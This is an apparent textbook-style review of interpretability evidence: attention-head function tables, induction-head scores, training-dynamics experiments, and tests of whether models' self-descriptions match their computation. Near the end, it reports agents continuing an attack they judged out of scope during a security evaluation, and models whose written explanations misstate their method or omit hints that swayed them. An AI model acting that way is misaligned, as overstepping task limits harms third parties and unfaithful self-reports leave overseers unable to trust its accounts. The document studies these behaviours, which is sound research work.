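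The result also depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by average change in loss, but 45% when measured by the average size of the change, whether helpful or harmful. Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% on the main measure, though none scored as high as this one, so the 76.9% is better compared with their scores than with zero. Both the weights and real text give good support for the OV half of the mechanism. The evidence for the QK half shows what one part of the query does, but the rest remains unexplained.

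### Inferring the function of every head

Both case studies began with heads that had already attracted attention. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, instead use OV tables to search all the heads in a model for a given function. They test for a relation such as "country to capital" by collecting pairs like France and Paris. For a relation with a set of pairs $D_R$, a head's score is

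$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \text{ is among the } k \text{ tokens that } s \text{ raises most}\,\right].$$

A head's score is the share of country–capital pairs for which attending to the country would put its capital among the head's top $k$ tokens. For most relations $k$ is 10, or 25 in models with larger vocabularies. The researchers count a head as implementing the relation if its score reaches 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparing with randomly initialised heads. They reverse the signs in the table to find heads that suppress the relation.

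They applied the method to 20 relations in six models with up to 70 billion parameters, and checked the scores in two ways. First, they tested whether a head's score agrees with what the head writes when the model processes a sentence such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations when they forced each head to attend only to the final word. But forcing attention this way creates the condition that the OV table assumes. With normal attention, the correlation for "country to capital" stayed at 0.85, while for "word to last letter" it fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

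The other check was to remove the highest-scoring heads and see what the model could no longer do. These are results for Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters:

| Relation | Normal accuracy | Relation heads removed | Same number of random heads removed | Accuracy on other tasks, before and after removing the relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
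| Copying a name | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

For countries and names, removing the heads destroyed the predicted ability and left the others intact. For comparatives, it also considerably damaged other abilities, so those heads are not specific to the task. Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at a time in this model, so the experiment shows that high-scoring heads matter as a group, but not that every one of them takes part. In the Llama-3.1 models the drops in performance were often smaller, but in 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded both the drops from removing random heads and the drops on other tasks.

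The method can also start from a head. Elhelo and Geva find the tokens whose vectors the head amplifies most, list what the head maps them to, and prompt GPT-4o to describe any pattern. In GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, this identified a pattern for 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but for only 20% to 60% in the earliest and last layers. One head mapped "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of cases, human judges matched GPT-4o's output on whether a pattern was present. Early heads may be harder to describe because they prepare information for later layers and do not yet operate on output tokens. The method also misses anything that pairs of single tokens can't express, such as idioms and positions.

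In GPT-2 small, the search recovered the name mover heads and the name-suppressing heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in the indirect object circuit. It also found 25 more heads with similar functions that earlier studies had not reported. Elhelo and Geva say that these may play no part in that circuit and may serve related tasks. Their method uses only the OV matrix, so it shows that a head would copy a name if it attended to one, but not whether the head ever attends to a name in an indirect object sentence.

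## Evidence read from attention patterns

Researchers find out where an attention head attends, which an OV table can't show, by running the model on a text and recording the head's attention pattern. For example, when GPT-2 small processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the name mover heads at the final position give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average.

An attention pattern doesn't show what information the head moves, which depends on the OV circuit, or whether any later component uses that information. Researchers who treat a pattern as evidence for a circuit need some other way to establish both.

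### How much a head moves from each position

A head's output is a sum of value vectors weighted by attention, so a token with a very small value vector contributes almost nothing even if it gets a large share of the attention. This happens often because the attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. Many heads then attend mostly to an uninformative token, such as the marker at the start of the text, whose value vector is small.

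Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the start marker and 10% to "Mary", and the two value vectors have lengths 0.2 and 6. These numbers are invented. The marker contributes a vector of length 0.18 and "Mary" one of length 0.6, so the raw pattern suggests that the head is mostly concerned with the marker when the larger contribution comes from the name. To avoid this mistake, researchers often plot a value-weighted pattern, which replaces each entry $A_{ij}$ with

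$$A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert,$$

where $\lVert v_j \rVert$ is the length of the value vector at position $j$.

Resting can also distort measurements. Olsson and colleagues report that some heads matched repeated text in real data but scored unusually low on artificial sequences without a start marker. They included a marker in one of their two main tests but accidentally left it out of the other.

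Value weighting corrects for the size of the vectors a head moves, but not for their content. Vectors of the same length can raise the logits of different tokens, or carry information that no later layer uses. The computation may also be spread over so many heads and layers that no single attention pattern shows it.

*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post, describes a toy model that looks up one bit in a memory, given the bit's address. Flipping the addressed bit changed the output to match about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time, so the model was reading the right cell. With a small memory, the attention patterns showed one layer gathering the address and the next attending to the addressed cell. With a larger memory, the final attention step barely concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses, and the bit's route could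 be traced only by copying activations between runs. The lack of a clear attention pattern is therefore poor evidence that a mechanism is absent, although one toy model can't show how common such cases are in language models.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before researchers analysed transformers as circuits, they often explained a model's answer by pointing to the words with the most attention. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace disputed this practice. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with an attention layer added. The attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed the word. Jain and Wallace could also substitute very different weights and get nearly the same prediction.

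In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the substitute weights separately for each example while holding the rest of the network fixed, so the substitutes did not come from any trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. A simpler model performed worse when given these weights than when given the original ones, which suggests that the original weights had captured something useful about the words. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation.

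Circuit analysis shows which attention heads have patterns that can be read directly and which don't. An induction head's pattern is informative because many of the model's predictions can be explained well by saying that the head attended to a particular token and copied it.

The previous-token head's attention pattern shows only that each token attends to the one before it. The head matters for induction because of its K-composition with the induction head, which neither head's pattern shows. A researcher who doesn't know about this composition might conclude that the previous-token head handles pairs of neighbouring words, and would be unable to explain why the induction head attends where it does.

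The same example casts doubt on one of the standards Jain and Wallace used, gradient-based importance, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. If an induction head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a slight change to the keys makes almost no difference, so the token that made the match possible can get a low gradient score. When attention and gradients disagree, then, attention isn't necessarily the one that is wrong.

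### Prefix matching and copying

An induction head has to attend to the right position and then raise the logit of the token there. Olsson and colleagues measure the first with a prefix-matching score and the second with a copying score.

Suppose a text consists of $L$ random tokens followed by the same $L$ tokens again. Position $L+i$ then holds a copy of the token at position $i$, and induction requires the head to attend to position $i+1$. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that the head gives to the required position:

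$$P = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} A_{L+i,\; i+1}.$$

Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeat the sequence four times after a start marker. They count attention to the right position in any earlier repeat and average over ten examples. A head that always puts all its attention in the right place scores 1. With 25 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly over every available position scores about 0.03.

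They again use sequences of 25 random tokens for the copying score. They multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its direct effect on each logit, subtract the average effect, and set negative values to zero so that only increases count. They then compare the increase for the attended token with the increases for all the tokens in the sequence. They scale the result to range from $-1$, if the head raises only other tokens, to 1, if it raises only the attended token.

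The copying score is a ratio, so a head that barely changes any logit can score as highly as one that decides the prediction. The score also leaves out what later layers do with the head's output. Neither score uses the model's actual prediction, so both count as prior evidence, although the copying score comes closer to a test of outputs.

Random tokens rule out the simpler copying found in one-layer models, because no random token is a more plausible continuation than any other. But when a sequence of 25 tokens repeats without a gap, the right position is always 24 places back. A head that always attended there, regardless of the text, would also score 1. Researchers can exclude this possibility by varying the length of the repeated sequence.

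In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues checked both scores against the weights. The copying score correlated well with how positive the OV circuit's eigenvalues were. The prefix-matching score correlated well with the sum of the eigenvalues of the matching term, the part of the QK circuit that compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. This agreement supports using the scores in larger models, where the weight analysis isn't available, but it doesn't show that the scores track the same mechanism there.

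Later studies differ in whether they measure both prefix matching and copying. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) combines a matching score on repeated random tokens with a copying score based on eigenvalues. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, use prefix matching alone. They argue that a high prefix-matching score is specific to induction heads, while many less relevant heads also copy. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. Prefix matching alone is a reasonable way to find candidates, but a high score does not guarantee that a head copies.

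### Three heads with different combinations of scores

Olsson and colleagues describe three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. All three meet the paper's definition of an induction head, but they behave differently on more structured text.

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying | What the head does on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copier | 0.75 | 0.89 | Repeats names and phrases that appeared earlier |
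| Translation head | 0.85 | 0.20 | Attends to the word in another language that corresponds to the next word |
| Pattern matcher | 0.94 | 0.69 | Attends to an earlier line that follows the same template |

Prefix matching alone would rank the literal copier last, although it copies most strongly. The translation head attends to the right position more reliably, but its copying score is far lower. On a passage given in English, French and German, its attention moves back and forth to follow differences in word order. Its direct effects favour the right translation on the whole, but it doesn't always directly raise the correct translation's logit when it attends to the matching word. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output before it affects the prediction. If so, a test of direct effects would underestimate what the head contributes.

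To study the pattern-matching head, researchers wrote lines that followed one of four templates, each ending in a colon and a number that identified the template. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which also combines a month and an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but follows a different template. On a range of similar problems, the head gave about 65% of its attention to correct positions.

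Olsson and colleagues selected these heads as illustrations, so the table doesn't show how often heads have one property without the other. Across their models, heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, especially among the highest scorers. This relationship was weaker in the larger models. A strong matching pattern is therefore some reason to expect copying, but researchers still have to test for it.

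### How researchers showed that name movers copy names

The work on name mover heads is a good example of combining an attention pattern with a test of copying. Wang and colleagues first used an intervention to find three heads in GPT-2 small that directly push the model's output towards the correct name. These heads attended strongly to that name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to.

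To test this, Wang and colleagues measured how much each head's output raised the logit of a name by taking the dot product of the output with the name's unembedding vector. They then compared this value with the head's attention to that name. Over 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81. The calculation leaves out the layer normalisation before the final logits, but attempts to include it gave similar correlations.

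The correlation links attention to output only in the sentences the researchers tried. To find out whether the heads copy names in general, they examined the OV circuit. They took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and converted the result to logits. This simulates what the head would write if it gave that token all its attention. The copy score is the percentage of samples in which the name's logit was among the five highest. Over 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

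The two results are complementary because the OV test shows what the heads would do if they attended to a name, and the attention pattern shows that they attend to the right name in these sentences. The comparison with average heads is needed because a score of 95% would mean little if most heads reached it.

Wang and colleagues also found two negative name movers, which attend to names in the same way as the name movers but write in the opposite direction, making the attended name less likely. One of them is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues later analysed. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, the negative name movers had a copy score of 98%, against 12% for an average head. Without the copying test, a researcher looking only at attention patterns would have put all five heads in one group, including the two that work against the correct answer.

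The tests don't explain why the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". That depends on the S-inhibition heads, and a researcher can't learn this from the name movers' attention patterns or OV matrices.

### Two definitions of an induction head

The term "induction head" has a mechanistic and a behavioural definition. Elhage and colleagues introduced it for small attention-only models and described a mechanism in which a previous-token head supplies the keys. Olsson and colleagues defined it by prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. Heads that use the mechanism will show this behaviour, but other mechanisms may also produce it.

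*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, argues that people often switch between the definitions of an induction head without noticing. They say that researchers understand the mechanism of induction heads, which is roughly true of small models, and then that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in large models. But researchers identified the heads in the second claim by their behaviour, and nobody has worked out their mechanism.

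Even in small models, simple matching rules do not fully explain an induction head's effect. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a test of this in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer attention-only models, his team replaced a head's real attention with an idealised version and compared the resulting loss with the loss from removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches of one token, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore depends on attention that neither matching rule describes.

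The behavioural definition has a different limitation. Repetition is almost the only pattern a model can use in a sequence of repeated random tokens, so a head might perform induction there only because the input doesn't allow its usual function. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points to four heads in GPT-2 small that rank in the top 10% on both scores. Two are name movers, and Wang and colleagues call the other two induction heads. All four count as induction heads by behaviour, but they have different functions in the indirect object circuit, where information from the induction heads reaches the name movers through the S-inhibition heads.

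The scores can also miss heads that use context heavily. In a reply below the post, its author described an experiment that tested one head at a time by replacing the distant part of its input text with text from elsewhere and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended strongly on the distant text but had low induction scores. These heads may perform a kind of induction that appears only in natural text, or they may do something else.

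Wang and colleagues confirmed that two induction heads in their circuit perform prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens, and used interventions to find the previous-token heads that the induction heads depend on. For lack of time, they omitted the weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues carried out, but they say that a full validation would require it.

### Whether the model depends on heads with the signature

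Researchers still use prefix matching to choose which heads to study. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies it to SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text. Prefix-matching heads were distributed similarly on random text, random speech and a mixture of the two, though their scores varied with the type of input. The heads that scored highest on speech gave relatively more attention to matching speech tokens in slow speech than in fast speech. The paper suggests this may help in-context learning, but a difference in attention doesn't establish that the model relies on those heads.

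Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this reliance by training models that should have stronger induction signatures than usual. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on natural text alone and others on natural text mixed with short copying exercises. Each exercise was a sequence of 20 random tokens, repeated in the same order (forward copying) or in reverse (backward copying). A third version mixed the two. The chance of inserting an exercise before a natural passage started at 50% and fell steadily to zero during training. Models of the same size received the same amount of computation.

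Researchers scored attention heads on 50,000 sequences of 500 random tokens, each repeated once. They chose this length partly so that the test would not resemble the 20-token exercises. Their score measures only prefix matching, so it doesn't establish that the heads copy.

At the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear about two or three layers earlier and in slightly greater numbers. At 0.13 billion parameters, the best-performing mixed-data model had five heads with a positive score, compared with three in the model trained on natural text alone. At 0.5 billion, the counts were eight and seven. These changes didn't reliably improve in-context learning. On 19 simple tasks that a model had to infer from ten examples, such as capitalising a word or choosing the last item in a list, the smaller models performed about as well whether or not their training included the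 exercises. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text alone was clearly better.

Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. At these model sizes, that always meant one head per layer. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the percentage change in the average score on the 19 tasks, first for removing the induction heads and then for removing the random heads.

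| Training data | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6, +17.0 | −14.6, −4.2 | −19.5, −4.0 |
| With forward copying | −4.9, +7.3 | −10.3, +3.8 | −14.5, −2.6 |
| With backward copying | −5.3, +5.3 | −8.3, −1.2 | −12.9, +0.7 |
| With mixed copying | −19.2, 0.0 | −12.5, 0.0 | −8.7, −4.0 |

Removing the induction heads harmed every model more than removing random heads did, so the signature helps to find heads that matter. At each size, the drop was largest in the model trained on natural text alone. Sabry and Belz conclude that this model depends on a few induction heads, while the copying exercises produce additional heads that can compensate when others are removed. They infer that a head can have a strong signature without being necessary.

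The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears from the first number in each cell. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had both the stronger signature and the larger drop. Its induction heads appeared earlier, and 12 had positive scores, compared with 6 in the forward-copying model. Signature and reliance agree at that size, so only the results at the two smaller sizes support separating them.

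At 0.13 billion parameters, removing random heads from the natural-text model improved its score by 17%, which suggests that the measurements are noisy. At 0.5 billion, natural text shows the largest drop relative to the unaltered model. Relative to removing random heads, however, forward copying shows the largest difference, at 14.1 percentage points, followed by mixed copying at 12.5 and natural text at 10.4.

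Sabry and Belz also acknowledge that the exercises replaced some natural text, which may explain part of the difference in performance. The models trained with exercises were worse at predicting held-out text at every size. The evidence therefore better supports the finding that more induction heads did not improve in-context learning in the smaller models than the claim that those models relied less on their induction heads.

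## Evidence from outputs that match the predicted steps

A model can contain a head with the attention pattern of an induction head and still not depend on it, so researchers also look at the model's outputs. They predict what the unaltered network should output if it uses the proposed mechanism, including which errors it should make, and compare this with what it actually outputs. A mismatch is evidence against the mechanism, unless another part of the network is overriding it. If the outputs match, the network could be using the proposed mechanism or any other that would produce the same outputs.

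### What an induction circuit should output

Researchers can give a model 25 different random tokens, followed by the same 25 in the same order. They measure how well it predicts each token by the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. If the tokens come from a vocabulary of 50,000, the average loss on the first pass can't be much below $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats, because the earlier tokens don't help predict the next one. On the second pass, an induction head can help predict every token except the first, because the token just before it, the 25th, has no earlier occurrence for the head to use. The loss should therefore stay high for the first token of the second pass and then drop sharply.

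Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a version of this test on a 1-billion-parameter model. They gave it 25 random tokens and then the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. After 5,000 training steps, the model was right 93.7% of the time. Because the tokens were random, the model could not have reached that score by using statistics about which words usually go together.

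Heads that match one token and heads that match several both pass this test, but a different text can distinguish them. Suppose the text contains "X A B", later "Y A C", and ends with "X A". A head that matches only "A" attends equally to "B" and "C", so the model should give them similar probabilities. A head that matches "X A" should favour "B". Researchers can narrow down the candidates this way, but outputs can't distinguish the previous-token design from the position-based one if both always find the same place in the text.

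*From Copying to Composition* (2026) applies the same idea to prompts that supply both worked examples and the mappings needed for a new case. The researchers design each prompt so that copying a similar example's answer gives one result and applying the mappings gives another, then compare the model's scores for the two.

A mechanism also shouldn't help on inputs where it doesn't apply. An induction circuit gives no advantage on random tokens that never repeat, so a model that still improved on them would be using another mechanism. *Behavioral Evidence*, a page from a project on the validity of mechanistic claims, recommends such negative tests. If a circuit thought to move names also accounted for arithmetic, researchers would have misidentified it or described it too narrowly.

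### Predictions made before and after seeing the outputs

An explanation that a researcher chooses after seeing the outputs usually fits them, because the researcher chose it to fit. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a forum post, gives an example from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was probably out of scope, and then continued. An observer might conclude that the agent cared more about success than about the limits of its task. If the agent had stopped, the same observer might have concluded that it understood and respected those limits. Because the observer could have explained either outcome, the explanation's fit is little evidence about the agent's internal computation.

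Since order makes no difference in Bayes' rule, the timing of a prediction matters only because it affects how many explanations the researcher could have picked. Suppose the right explanation is certain to agree with a set of outputs, and each wrong one has a 10% chance of agreeing by accident. If a researcher commits to one explanation and it agrees, the likelihood ratio is $1/0.1 = 10$. Now suppose the researcher looks at the outputs first and tries out 20 explanations. If all 20 are wrong, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one fits is

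$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

Finding an explanation that fits is then only about $1/0.88 \approx 1.1$ times as likely if the right one is among the 20 as it is if the right one is missing.

Testing the explanation on new data solves the problem, provided the researcher no longer adjusts the explanation. For the forum post, a researcher trained a transformer with 599,296 parameters to add three-digit numbers and looked for components that carried out parts of the addition. The researcher then stopped changing the list of candidate mechanisms and tested them on unused examples. Some mechanisms that had seemed to match the arithmetic well on the original examples failed on the new ones.

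*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets out a stricter procedure for experiments on a model's internals, which suits tests of outputs equally well. Researchers build their method on one part of the data, settle the remaining choices on a second part, and analyse a third part once. If the result on the third part is bad, they can't replace the method and try again, because trying methods until one succeeds is a search, and a success found that way isn't evidence.

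### Mrs Dursley and Mrs Potter

Errors that a proposed circuit predicts can be especially informative, because rival explanations often predict an improvement in the same place. For example, Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the period of training in which induction heads form.

Most of the changes involved repeated tokens. The phrase "The Dursleys" occurs several times, and the model became much better at predicting "leys", the last token of the phrase. "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. An induction head that matches earlier occurrences of "Mrs" would attend to the start of "Dursley" and raise its logit, which lowers the probability of "Potter". The model did get worse at this token and wrongly predicted the "D" of "Dursley".

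A model that was only learning more English should have improved on both names, or at least not have become worse at the second. The error is therefore better evidence of copying from the context than of general improvement, but it doesn't distinguish an induction circuit from other ways of copying what followed "Mrs". Elhage and colleagues had already described the induction mechanism in an earlier paper, so nobody adjusted it to fit this passage. But Olsson and colleagues chose the two tokens as illustrations and call the passage "a single piece of anecdata".

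### A sudden change during training

The comparison with *Harry Potter* was part of a study of how 34 transformers changed during training. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's average loss at the 50th token of a text and at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. With a difference of 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$).

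Induction heads, which the researchers identified by their prefix-matching scores, appeared in the same period of training. The overall loss also fell faster for a while, leaving a bump in the training curve. One-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump and never developed much in-context learning. This exception follows from the mechanism, because an induction head's keys depend on information from a head in an earlier layer.

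Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that could explain the timing, and some small models changed in the same way when trained on a different dataset. They still list several reasons for caution:

- For large models they had only about 15 snapshots from the whole of training, so two changes could seem simultaneous without being so.
- Both changes might have a common cause. For example, the model might be learning at that point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible and many other mechanisms too.
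- In-context learning stays near 0.4 nats afterwards, but its mechanism may change. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving, and a reduction of 0.4 nats from a lower starting loss is probably harder to achieve, so new mechanisms may be contributing.

More than 75% of the final in-context learning appears during the window. Given these possibilities, that figure isn't necessarily the share due to induction heads. The evidence that induction heads account for in-context learning is stronger for the moment of the change than for the fully trained model.

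Agreement across 34 models is also weaker evidence than 34 independent results would be, because all the models except the runs on another dataset trained on the same tokens in the same order. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the number of tokens a model needs before induction heads form depends on the amount of text in each training step and the length of each passage. Reducing either makes the heads form after fewer tokens but more steps. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore does not apply to all models, and models with similar training should be expected to form induction heads at similar times.

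### Giving one-layer models a way to do induction

To go beyond a coincidence in time, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. In an ordinary head $h$, the key $k_j^h$ at position $j$ comes from that position alone. In the altered "smeared key" version, the head uses

$$\tilde{k}_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right) k_{j-1}^h,$$

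where $\alpha^h$ is a number that training adjusts and $\sigma$ converts it into a proportion between 0 and 1. If the proportion is close to zero, the key at each position is almost entirely the key of the token before. In the text "A B C A", the position of "B" then has the key of "A". The final "A" matches it, and the head attends to "B" and can copy it without help from a previous-token head.

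The researchers tested two hypotheses. If induction is the main source of the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the jump, and deeper models might show it earlier than usual. If induction is one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results agreed with the first prediction, as one-layer models developed in-context learning and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual.

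The smeared-key experiment also weakens the case for a common cause. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so learning to combine layers can't be what produces its in-context learning. But smeared keys give every head information about two neighbouring tokens, and a head might use that for something other than induction. Olsson and colleagues regard the experiment as weak evidence about larger models. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, which allows for other mechanisms in bigger models and later in training.

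### Training a model not to copy

Şahin and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, making copying less useful during training. They ignored the model's loss wherever the correct token completed a pair that had already occurred in the text, which removed 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal. After 5,000 steps, the altered model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A control model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop in accuracy was due to which tokens the researchers excluded.

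They then tested both models on tasks that require inferring a rule from examples and giving an answer that may not appear in the text. For instance, the correct continuation of "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo". Over 34 such tasks, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. When the researchers excluded cases where the right answer appeared among the examples and could be copied, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the altered model rose to 22.1%. The two models acquired this ability at similar points in training, although the altered one never went through the sudden change.

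The experiment also changes how to interpret the rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats. On ordinary text, the altered model seemed to get worse on this measure during training. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only passages in which copying could not predict either the 50th or the 500th token. On those passages, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and there was no statistically significant difference between the models. The original measure mostly reflects copying, so its rise when copying heads form is less surprising. This supports the claim that induction heads cause the jump but undermines the further claim that the jump marks the start of in-context learning in general.

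The altered model kept some ability to copy and some induction heads, though these were fewer and weaker. Both models did poorly on the 34 tasks. The results show that a model can learn such tasks without the usual burst of copying, but induction heads may still contribute to them.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

Induction requires several steps to work together, and a training curve doesn't show which of them delayed the change. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) separated the steps with a method they call clamping. From the start of training, they set some activations to the values a working circuit would produce and let the network learn the rest.

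The networks were transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Each input showed two handwritten characters with a label after each, followed by another example of one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the network couldn't memorise them. It first learned to answer with one of the two labels in the input, which gave about 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

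Singh and colleagues list five steps. A first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies information about it forward. A second-layer head picks out the right information for its queries, keys and values, matches the query to a key, and copies the label at the matching position to the output. They then clamped different combinations of steps:

| Clamped | Still to learn | Course of learning |
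|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | All other steps | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a much sharper change, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth curve |
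| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth curve |

They conclude that three parts develop smoothly when the others are already in place: the first layer, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying. The sudden change comes from their interaction. To see why, let three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the progress of the three parts, and suppose the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2.$$

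Training changes $a$ at a rate proportional to $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this expression is about 0.01. If $a$ is 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, so $a$ changes about 90 times faster. While every part is weak, improving any one of them hardly helps, so the loss barely changes until all three have grown. This is a simplified version of a toy model that Singh and colleagues use.

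Dividing the circuit into parts also explained how the data affects when the network changes. The full network changed later when the data had more kinds of character, and the clamped networks showed that matching took longer to learn while copying did not. More labels also delayed the full network, but this time it was copying that took longer. The two delays look alike in the full network's loss. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as the easy part, so this result corrected the account of how the circuit develops.

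The evidence comes from small networks on an artificial task. Unlike the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, these networks had a second layer that took some of its values from first-layer heads. The experiments did not test whether the same three parts set the timing in language models.

### When a model describes its own steps

A language model can also output a description of how it reached an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared such a description with the computation inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They traced the computation with attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence one another and the output. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer,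 it wrote instead that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The graphs are incomplete, but an intervention supports what they show about last digits. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a citation where the model had to supply the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998.

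The researchers think the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training on people's explanations teaches it to write what a person would write, whatever method it uses itself. Its description is therefore a poor test of the mechanism, because a model could produce the same description whether or not it carries digits.

The sums might help show which method a model uses only if some of them are wrong. If a model sometimes failed to carry, its answers would be ten too low, and only on sums that require a carry. An error in estimating the approximate size could make the answer ten too high or too low on any sum. But if a model makes no mistakes on two-digit addition, researchers have no errors to compare.

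Some researchers think that models may still have useful access to their own computation. Under what Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, a model with suitable prompting or training can report internal variables that nobody could reliably infer from its behaviour. Accurate reports are not enough to establish this. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) require a model's information about itself to be more reliable than what an outsider could obtain with the same or less computation. They asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, so their answers could have come from general knowledge of how text generated at different temperatures looks.

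A model trained to give correct reports about an internal signal can learn to produce them without using that signal. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) used a task in which researchers could check whether a report depended on the signal it described. Ordinary fine-tuning produced reports that bypassed the signal, and intervening on the signal during training reduced this.

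The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. Some studies found that models trained to describe their own activations did so better than other models could. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this advantage to the architecture, since a model already works with its own representations and another model has to learn to translate them.

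### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test whether this reasoning mentions something known to have affected the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews such studies and cites one in which reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time.

Eftekharizadeh measured a similar gap in explanations written after the answer. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points from a baseline of about 22%. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models he tested named the expert's opinion as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

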